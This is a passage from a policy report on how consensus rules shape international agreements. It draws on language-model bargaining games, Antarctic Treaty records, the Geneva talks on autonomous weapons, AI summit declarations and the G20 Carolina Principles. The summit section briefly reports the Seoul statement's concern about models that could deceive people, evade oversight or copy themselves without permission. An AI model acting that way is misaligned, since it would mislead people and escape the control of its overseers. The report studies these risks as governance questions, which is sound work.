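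A second set of 60 games used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and required unanimity. Before the proposer chose an offer, the group most at risk could request a plan. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
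| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered Plan 2, the best plan for its own group. The requesting group would have lost 9 points under it, so its representative voted no and everyone received the fallback. The proposer's group got 41 points, although Plan 4 would have given it 57 and also left the other two groups better off.

In all 60 games, the group at risk requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended in such an agreement. When a second copy of the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Voters never saw these counts. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have harmed the requesting group.

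Even 31 out of 60 is only about what choosing at random would have produced, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. Putting the requesting group's plan to the vote would have produced such an offer every time.

In these games, the requesting group would look like the obstacle in the voting record, even though it had asked for a deal that was good for everyone. The chair of a treaty negotiation might therefore achieve more by asking likely objectors for a text they could accept and then proposing it than by pressing them to give up their vetoes.

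Ali's proposers knew every group's payoffs. Real talks are harder because governments often hide theirs, so a chair could not simply count who would gain. But they are also easier in that diplomats can revise their offers, while Ali's proposers could make only one final offer. Ali tested the counts on a single model and only under unanimity. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better proposals.

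### Why states let texts pass

In Ali's games, each representative had to vote yes or no. Under consensus, a government can also stand aside, and van Elteren and Kleshnina model when it will do so.

In their illustration, taking a public position costs a state 0.5 and a veto costs a further 0.25. The state also gains 0.5 if a decision passes, which it gives up by blocking. It therefore vetoes only if its opposition exceeds the sum of these amounts, 1.25, plus the value of any future cooperation it would lose. It supports a text openly only if it favours the text by more than 0.5. These examples show what follows:

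| State's view of the text | Future cooperation a veto would cost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| In favour by 1 | 0 | Supports |
| In favour by 0.3 | 0 | Stands aside |
| Opposed by 1 | 0 | Stands aside |
| Opposed by 2 | 1 | Stands aside |
| Opposed by 1.5 | 0.1 | Vetoes |

The first four states all let the text pass, so a record of its adoption alone does not show whether a state supported the text or strongly disliked it. It also does not show whether the proposer weakened the text to avoid a veto.

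The member least willing to let a text pass limits what the group can adopt, and that member may not be the strongest opponent. In the table, the state opposed by 1.5 vetoes because it has little to lose by doing so, while the state opposed by 2 has more at stake and stands aside. A government with few other interests in a forum may be harder to win over than one that dislikes the text more.

A veto can also hide opposition from other states. When one state is already blocking a proposal, other opponents can stay silent and avoid any repercussions of blocking it themselves. Negotiators who satisfy the visible objector may then discover another.

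### How flexible proposals weaken threats

States sometimes accept a demanding text because they fear what would follow a veto. In another version of the model, two states take turns making proposals. If a text of strictness *x* is accepted, the proposer gains *x* and the other state loses *x*. If the other state vetoes the text, it loses 0.5. When the future does not matter, the other state will therefore reject any text stricter than 0.5.

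Now suppose each state values the next round at 80% of the current one, and a veto would end real cooperation, leaving only texts with no effect. The responding state will then accept a strictness of up to 0.9, which is 0.5 × (1 + 0.8). It accepts the burden now because it will benefit when its own turn comes.

This threat fails if proposers can write any text. After a veto, the next proposer would do better to offer a mild text of 0.5, which the other state would accept, than an empty one. The states know this in advance, so neither has reason to believe the threat. They can still agree in every round, but only on texts of 0.5. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show that limiting the available texts, setting a minimum strictness or making texts harder to change can preserve the threat under some conditions. For an AI agreement, the freedom to dilute a text may make adoption easier but reduce the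 strictness states are willing to accept.

Frequent agreement is also weak evidence that an arrangement is stable. Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained pairs of simple learning programs to bargain for two million rounds. In one setting where relationships usually lasted a long time, the pairs agreed in 95% of the final rounds. But only 0.3% of pairs had learned strategies that neither program could improve on in any situation. Most of the weaknesses lay in situations the programs rarely met, such as the aftermath of a dispute. When the programs started with more optimistic expectations, they agreed in only 77% of rounds, but 38–39% of pairs passed this test of their strategies. The numbers depend heavily on the setup, and failing the test does not mean that cooperation will collapse.

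### The Antarctic record

The meetings held under the Antarctic Treaty offer evidence from real governments. Twenty-nine states have decision-making rights, and any one of them can block a substantive measure at a meeting it attends. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 1,595 working papers that governments submitted between 1991 and 2025. They used words in the titles to separate proposals to revise existing arrangements ("amendment", "updated management plan") from proposals for new ones ("designation", "establishment"). After they removed reports, procedural papers, unclassified titles and papers without a usable outcome, 366 remained.

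| Outcome at the meeting where the paper was submitted | Revisions | New proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Formal measure or other instrument adopted | 220 (80%) | 34 (38%) |
| Agreed without an instrument | 11 (4%) | 22 (24%) |
| Deferred or referred elsewhere | 37 (13%) | 27 (30%) |
| Not agreed | 6 (2%) | 6 (7%) |
| Noted | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 276 | 90 |

The meeting seldom refused new proposals outright. More often, it postponed them or agreed on something less formal, so a count of recorded vetoes would miss most of the difference.

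The gap in adoption between revisions and new proposals is 42 percentage points. It falls to 28 (95% interval 17 to 41) when van Elteren and Kleshnina compare papers from similar periods, on similar subjects and handled by the same body. Much of the gap also closes with time. Among proposals that sought a formal instrument and had a clear later outcome, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals had produced one within two meetings. The adjusted gap at that point was 10 points, and two alternative ways of matching papers to later instruments gave gaps too small to distinguish from zero. Consensus clearly slowed new proposals, but the evidence that it blocked them permanently is much weaker.

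The coding adds some uncertainty. Language models helped extract the outcomes from meeting reports, and van Elteren and Kleshnina then checked 124 disputed or corrected cases against the sources, again with help from models. The reviewers, who could see the earlier classifications, reversed four adoptions and excluded one paper. Dropping all 111 disputed or weakly supported classifications leaves adoption rates of 69% for revisions and 37% for new proposals, so the immediate gap does not depend on those cases. However, van Elteren and Kleshnina noticed the pattern while studying these records, so they are not an independent test of it.

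Revisions may have been easier to agree on than new proposals for several reasons. A failed revision usually leaves the old rule in force, so only the change is at stake, and it may be small. Many revisions also came from scheduled reviews of management plans, and new proposals may have been more ambitious. Governments can revise only what they have already adopted, so revisions tend to concern subjects on which agreement was possible.

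### Adopting a first rule and revising it later

The Antarctic cases suggest that whether governments should adopt a weak AI agreement now and strengthen it later depends on the kind of revision. China was willing to update a narrow rule but not to accept a broad new one. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin. China opposed it in later years too, and the 2026 meeting again put off a decision. Yet in 2025 China co-proposed an updated plan for a single penguin colony at Amanda Bay, and that year's meeting adopted it.

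A proposal presented as a revision can also be a major expansion. In 2022 China and Russia objected to a plan to merge and enlarge two protected marine areas. The United States then revised the plan to restore the original boundaries and exclude the top 20 metres of water. The commission that manages Southern Ocean fisheries approved this version in 2023, and the treaty meeting adopted it in 2024. But cutting back a proposal does not always secure agreement. The sponsors of a proposed marine reserve off East Antarctica reduced it from seven areas to three between 2012 and 2015, but it was still a draft in 2025.

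For frontier AI, updating a computing threshold to keep pace with better algorithms would resemble the routine revisions, provided the threshold still covered much the same models. Adding foreign inspections or a cap on training would be closer to a new proposal, even if negotiators called it an amendment. A state that accepted an agreement because it was weak would have strong reason to block such a change. Negotiators who expect to need inspections should therefore try to include at least a limited form of them in the first text, along with scheduled reviews. The first text should also stay in force if a review fails.

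Relations between the major powers may worsen after an agreement is made, and a revision procedure that worked while they cooperated may then work badly. In a sample of statements from Antarctic meetings, the share of Russia's statements that expressed disagreement rose from 7% before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to 44% afterwards. The share for other states rose only from 5% to 6%. The disagreements counted include reservations that did not block anything, so these figures do not measure vetoes.

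Governments may also adopt measures and then fail to bring them into force. The Antarctic meetings adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009. None has entered into force, because each still lacks the approvals it needs. If the same happened to a first AI agreement, later negotiators would have a text to amend, but no rule would be in force if they couldn't agree on changes.

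## Autonomous weapons talks at the UN in Geneva

The longest test of a consensus rule on AI concerns weapons rather than frontier models. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons use no AI. The talks leave civilian AI to other bodies, such as the panel and dialogue the UN General Assembly created for it.

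The Geneva talks are still a useful case because the states with the most advanced technology are the least willing to accept limits, and each has a veto. The same is likely to be true in any consensus negotiation on frontier AI. But many more countries can build an autonomous drone than a frontier model, and campaigners report that armies already use such weapons in combat.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the parties that accept it. A state that dislikes a proposed protocol could therefore stay out and let the others adopt it. Opponents of rules on autonomous weapons have instead tried to stop negotiations from starting, much as India blocked a WTO investment agreement that would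 not have bound it. They may expect a protocol to put pressure on them even if they never join.

### From informal meetings to "elements of an instrument"

The parties control the talks through mandates, which set a group's task and deadline. When a mandate expires, any party can block the next one. The first mandate, in 2013, allowed only informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings, the parties created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

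In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding treaty to preserve human control over the critical functions of weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) reports that most of the 88 states at the meeting wanted negotiations. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed them. France and Germany suggested a non-binding political declaration, but the same five states also opposed any other new measures. Participants could agree only to keep exploring options.

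The 2021 review conference ended in much the same way. Russia, the United States and others prevented a mandate for negotiations, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The Japan Times (2021) adds Japan. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text clarifying what existing law requires.

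In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". States that disagreed about whether new rules should be binding could accept this task and work on the same text.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024, and the group revised it over the next two and a half years. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) included aqualification common in such talks, that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. This condition lets a government accept a paragraph provisionally and withdraw its agreement if it dislikes the rest. But it also lets a few states reopen settled passages at the end, when the others have the most to lose from failure.

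The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute demands for fundamental changes in the group's final week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final version left out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those four properties would matter for frontier AI too, since an outside inspector would need to know whether a model has them.

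The report kept a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which the American delegation said the group had long been unable to achieve. It also affirmed that complying with the laws of war requires human control and judgment, and listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Norway, Cuba and the Red Cross regretted the cuts but considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

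### What states wanted from the review conference

At the September meeting, Russia called the CCW the best forum for the subject and said discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. It wanted the expert group to continue as a place for discussion, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and technical subgroups, but avoided saying whether the result should be binding. Israel stressed that the agreed elements did not settle the legal form of any future text. News agencies reported in November that all three countries opposed binding rules.

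Other states had similar reservations. India wanted the expert group to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Türkiye had told the group that its work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing session. Persuading Russia and the United States might therefore not have been enough to secure a treaty.

China supported the continuous development of rules and a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which left it free to accept or reject almost any proposal. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, called China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has also discussed military AI with the United States outside these talks.

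The European governments differed mainly on how hard to push for negotiations. Austria, Ireland and Norway wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Ireland ruled out simply renewing the old one. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. Germany and the United Kingdom did not insist on negotiations. Germany hoped for a "meaningful instrument", and the United Kingdom asked for a way forward with broad support.

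Support for negotiations had grown quickly. More than 40 states backed them at the start of the expert group's session in March 2026, and more than 70 did by the end of that week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the review conference launch negotiations on a binding agreement, according to WFTV's *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules*. By the conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules.

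A two-thirds rule would probably have produced a different result. If all 128 parties had voted, the proposal would have needed 86 votes. Some of the 100 supporters may not have been parties, but in September only six of the 76 supporters were not.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

The review conference opened on Monday, 16 November 2026, and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Without consensus on this point, the conference could not adopt an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the dispute into closed consultations.

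Russia had used this objection before, forcing the parties to hold their whole 2023 annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the same thing happened a year later. In 2025 the parties agreed to a shortened format and finished the annual meeting in 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reports.

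When a consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, a reluctant state has many opportunities to use up the available time without rejecting the proposal itself. In 2026 Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support" on the day the agenda failed. Delegates met behind closed doors for much of the week, so observers could not see who objected to what.

By the time the talks were due to end, at 6 p.m. on Friday, the president's drafts had already moved a long way towards the opponents' position. One draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate the existing laws of war as they apply to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. States would develop further rules only "where appropriate".

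Russia still repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments that day. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around the president, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The delegates later had to leave the main hall because technicians needed it for the opening of the world chess championship. They continued in a smaller room upstairs, and 15 of them held a separate discussion on a staircase.

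One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was still actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied to such accounts that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Both may have been right, because in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, opponents stay silent when another state is already blocking a text. The October vote at the UN, in which the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting no, also suggests that Russia was not alone.

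The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that negotiators had spent hours on a handful of words. According to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*, Thöni said afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate". The procedural disputes also left no time for the conference's formal review of the convention.

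### What the new mandate requires

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws, alongside "other possible measures". In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

| | Mandate of 2023 | What treaty supporters wanted | Mandate of November 2026 |
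|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Formulate elements of an instrument | Negotiate an instrument | Elaborate an instrument |
| Legal form | Left open | Binding protocol | Left open, with a recommendation due in 2028 |
| Time | Three years | One year, in the campaigners' proposal | Two years |

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate leaves the legal form open, which is probably a bigger concession than the change of verb.

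A month earlier, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The committee decides by majority, so the five opponents could not block the resolution. In Geneva, any of them except North Korea, which is not a party to the CCW, could have blocked the mandate alone.

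But the vote overstates support for a strict treaty. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so a government can vote for it without accepting any duties. "An instrument" can also mean a non-binding text. About 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva, fewer than the 163, though the CCW also has fewer members than the Assembly.

Opposition among the major powers has become more open. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the Assembly adopted an earlier resolution on these weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States and Israel may have moved into opposition because the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, while the 2024 one set up a meeting.

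### A diluted text or a first step

Campaigners blamed a few military powers for the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a 14th year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Under the timetable the parties chose, they will not begin to settle the legal form until two years after that date, while the technology continues to spread.

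Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement. The parties had never before agreed to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons, and Russia, the United States, Israel and China all remained in the process. Nakamitsu argued that a binding treaty was still possible. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

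The campaigners' account explains the wording better. Supporters asked for binding negotiations and lost both "binding" and "negotiate", although they far outnumbered the opponents. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts roughly this outcome. The September report had been softened similarly, so the expert group will start from a text that the reluctant states have already weakened once.

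The opponents also compromised. Russia had asked for a forum for discussion, and Türkiye had opposed any step towards a binding instrument, but they accepted a mandate that calls for an instrument, sets a date and expressly mentions a protocol as one possible form.

They probably accepted the weak mandate because the alternative had become worse for them. The expert group had completed its old mandate and would have had no further work without a new one. Supporters could then have taken the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto and had just lost a vote by 163 to 5. Russia had said it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, and a weak mandate kept it there.

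Supporters could also have rejected the text and kept their original demand, but they would have left Geneva with nothing. Meyer of Brazil, which had co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations, told journalists that leaving "with empty hands" would be terrible for the world and for the UN. Opponents may have taken this to mean that Brazil would settle for very little.

These talks moved forward because states worked on the content first and left the legal form until later. A frontier-AI negotiation could do the same, but states may then spend years on a text without learning whether it will bind anyone. In the CCW, any party can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

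### Leaving the forum

Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate without the states that keep blocking one. They have done so for two other kinds of weapon the CCW covers. In 1996 its parties restricted landmines further but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to draft a ban in what became known as the Ottawa process. They negotiated the text in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

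In 2006, the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Norway then started the similar Oslo process, through which 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008.

When the CCW took up cluster munitions again, it was the states favoring stricter rules that blocked agreement this time. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states refused to accept it, many because they had already committed to the full ban. They might have welcomed the same protocol in 2006, but by 2011 they had the full ban to fall back on.

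The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was adopted by vote after attempts at consensus failed. The UN General Assembly had called a conference to negotiate it by consensus. A first attempt failed in 2012 after the United States asked for more time, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Five days later, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Changing the decision rule was enough to get the treaty adopted because the negotiators had already worked out terms that most major exporters could accept.

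| Treaty | Approximate number of parties | Major states outside | What the parties have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 160 | China, India, Russia, United States | Destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | 110 | Brazil, China, India, Russia, United States | Destroyed all the stocks they had declared by the end of 2023 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | 115 | India, Russia, United States | Accepted a duty to assess arms exports and refuse some of them |

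States that stay out of a treaty at first sometimes join later. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

The treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions have had less influence on the main military powers in wartime. The United States limited its own use of antipersonnel mines in 2014, but relaxed the limits in 2020 and supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024. It also sent Ukraine cluster munitions, and Russia has used both kinds of weapon there.

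Even committed parties may leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) describes these withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for the Geneva talks.

Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if only states that did not make them joined. Singapore made the same point in September 2026, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. The landmine precedent is only a partial answer to this objection, because many of the states that joined the Mine Ban Treaty had mines to destroy, whereas a ban among states without autonomous weapons would at first remove nothing. Such a ban could still discourage those states from buying the weapons and make it harder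 for others to use them openly.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI, because a cap on training would do little without the United States and China, and neither would need to buy models from the members. The Arms Trade Treaty is the more useful precedent if the pivotal states accept a text but a few others block it. The Ottawa and Oslo processes suit rules that are useful even if only a smaller group adopts them, such as limits on how the group's own governments use AI.

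A believable threat to leave can also help supporters inside a consensus forum, because it leaves opponents worse off if they block agreement. In September 2026 this threat was weaker than it appeared from the voting numbers. South Africa wanted binding negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW. Brazil called the convention the best path to meaningful rules but said the goal could not wait indefinitely.

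## AI summits and the G20

National leaders and technology ministers have mostly dealt with AI through non-binding declarations, which they produce under two different rules. At the AI summits, the host proposes a text and each government decides whether to sign it, so a government that refuses cannot stop the others. In the G20, a group of large economies, ministers issue a text in the name of all the members, so any member can block it.

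Some of these declarations deal with frontier AI more directly than the Geneva talks do. However, a government gives up very little by endorsing one, so its endorsement is weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty.

### Safety in the summit declarations

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, as participants. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised only to study the risks together and to develop national policies, which could differ.

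Governments went into more detail in Seoul six months later. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, but China signed neither. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

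At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention the thresholds. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a milder concern than biological weapons. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents. The statement still uses the word "safe" but omits the severe dangers described in Seoul.

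The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

| Text | Signatories | US | China | Strongest language on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | Help with weapons; evading human oversight |
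| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes | Risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" |

The growing number of signatories probably explains part of the change, since a host who wants more signatures has to remove wording that governments object to. But in Seoul the larger group signed the more specific text, and at Bletchley both the United States and China accepted the word "catastrophic".

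Changes in the aims of hosts and governments seem to matter more. France wanted to promote AI adoption and attract investment, and CSIS reports that it announced commitments of more than €109 billion. It also invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people. Donald Trump, who was much more sceptical of AI regulation than his predecessor, had returned to the US presidency three weeks before the Paris summit.

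### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The US government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should take priority over safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

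Britain's official complaint was almost the opposite. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the hard questions of national security.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was difficult to identify what in the statement the British government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it hoped British companies could keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed the United States in refusing. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was willing to differ from the United States on some subjects.

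Under a consensus rule, either country could have blocked the statement, and satisfying one might have made it less acceptable to the other. Signing was optional, so the other 60 participants could go ahead without them. The text also seems to have been largely settled before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all delegations had voted for the EU to endorse it.

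The drawback was that the country with the most frontier developers did not sign the statement. News coverage focused on the two refusals, and some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits.

### How New Delhi won the American signature

Governments that agree on little else endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. India released it a day late to collect more signatures, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), which also reports criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Endorsements continued to rise after the summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 countries and organisations in endorsing it.

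The US government still did not support international rules on AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), President Trump's science adviser recalled Vance's attempt in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. Brookings notes that Kratsios also said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

The United States accepted passages on energy efficiency and wider access to AI, although it had reportedly been unhappy with environmental and inclusive language in Paris. It may have accepted them because the New Delhi text described almost every initiative as "voluntary". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week that was strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

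No state has a formal veto over an opt-in declaration. But if the host badly wants a particular government's signature, it will leave out anything that government would refuse to sign, which gives that government something close to a veto. The United States would not sign the text France published but was willing to sign India's.

### The Carolina Principles

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It decides by consensus, and its presidency rotates each year. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and leads the drafting.

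The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. On 1 September it opened a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, by pressing the other members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The next day the ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026).

The principles list 24 aims to help new technologies move from research to widespread use. Under these, governments should fund basic research, simplify permits for pilot projects and buy innovative products. They should offer "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. They should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and direct any new regulation at gaps in those rules. They should also consider what society loses when regulation delays a useful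 technology.

The ministers left out almost everything that would matter in a frontier-AI agreement. The principles do not mention AI by name or address testing models before release, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. A longer ministerial statement by the G20 (2026) does discuss AI, but mainly its use in public services, workers' skills and copyright. The word "safety" appears there once, in a passage on comparing product data between trading partners. The ministers also affirmed that consumers would decide through competition which AI models best met their needs.

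The American chair did not get everything it wanted. Neither adopted text calls on members to avoid creating new regulators, although Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, and Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, report that the principles do. The reports may reflect an earlier draft or the way American officials described the deal. The ministers also acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles and left room for "risk-based" regulation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said getting everyone to agree had taken an "enormous amount of work".

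The chair's largest advantage was probably choosing the subject. Lutnick said that innovation as a driver of growth was the topic that "brought us together", according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. A government that wanted a passage on dangerous models could threaten to block the whole text but could not force the chair to add the passage. The representatives in Ali's bargaining games had the same problem.

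The chair can also influence who attends, so a consensus of those present need not include every member. Infocom reports that all 20 members supported the principles, although the G20 has 21. President Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, and the ministers issued the principles in the name of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

### Why China, Russia and the EU let the principles pass

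The principles were easy to accept because each government could endorse them without changing its own policy, but for the same reason they constrain almost no government. The ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". Kratsios said the principles would work within any legal system, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

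The text posed little threat to China because it required no inspections, set no limits on models, and let Beijing keep its own AI rules. Business Standard reports that in the same week, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. The text avoided that dispute because it had no safety requirements. Chinese President Xi Jinping was also due to meet Trump in Washington a few weeks later, so a veto might have hurt relations with the United States.

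The ministerial statement touched on American complaints about China. Members agreed to "seek to identify and address" forced technology transfer and "unnecessary" rules that require data to stay in the country. But a government can accept this wording and still maintain that its own rules are necessary.

Russia could endorse a text that left decisions about technology to national governments, and it took a similar position on autonomous weapons in Geneva that month.

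The European Union had more reason to object, because it already regulates AI and its officials were worried about recent attacks by AI models. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said governments should prepare together for such risks. But the principles did not require the EU to change its laws. The ministers also used several terms common in European policy, including "trustworthy" and "human-centric", and repeatedly referred to data protection and existing legal frameworks. European negotiators may have asked for this language, but the published texts do not show who proposed it.

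Europe also had more to lose from a quarrel with the United States than from a weak declaration. The United States was using tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax its digital rules, and in June it had temporarily barred foreigners, including European allies, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models.

These explanations are partly inference, because a government that stands aside does not have to give its reasons. They fit van Elteren and Kleshnina's model of why states stand aside. Endorsement by all the members therefore does not show that they all share the American view of AI.

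Governments can quickly agree on a text by consensus when it imposes few rules. Under the principles, each government keeps its own policies, as it would have if the talks had failed. A cap on training would be different because it would leave some states worse off than having no agreement.

### Britain's turn in the chair

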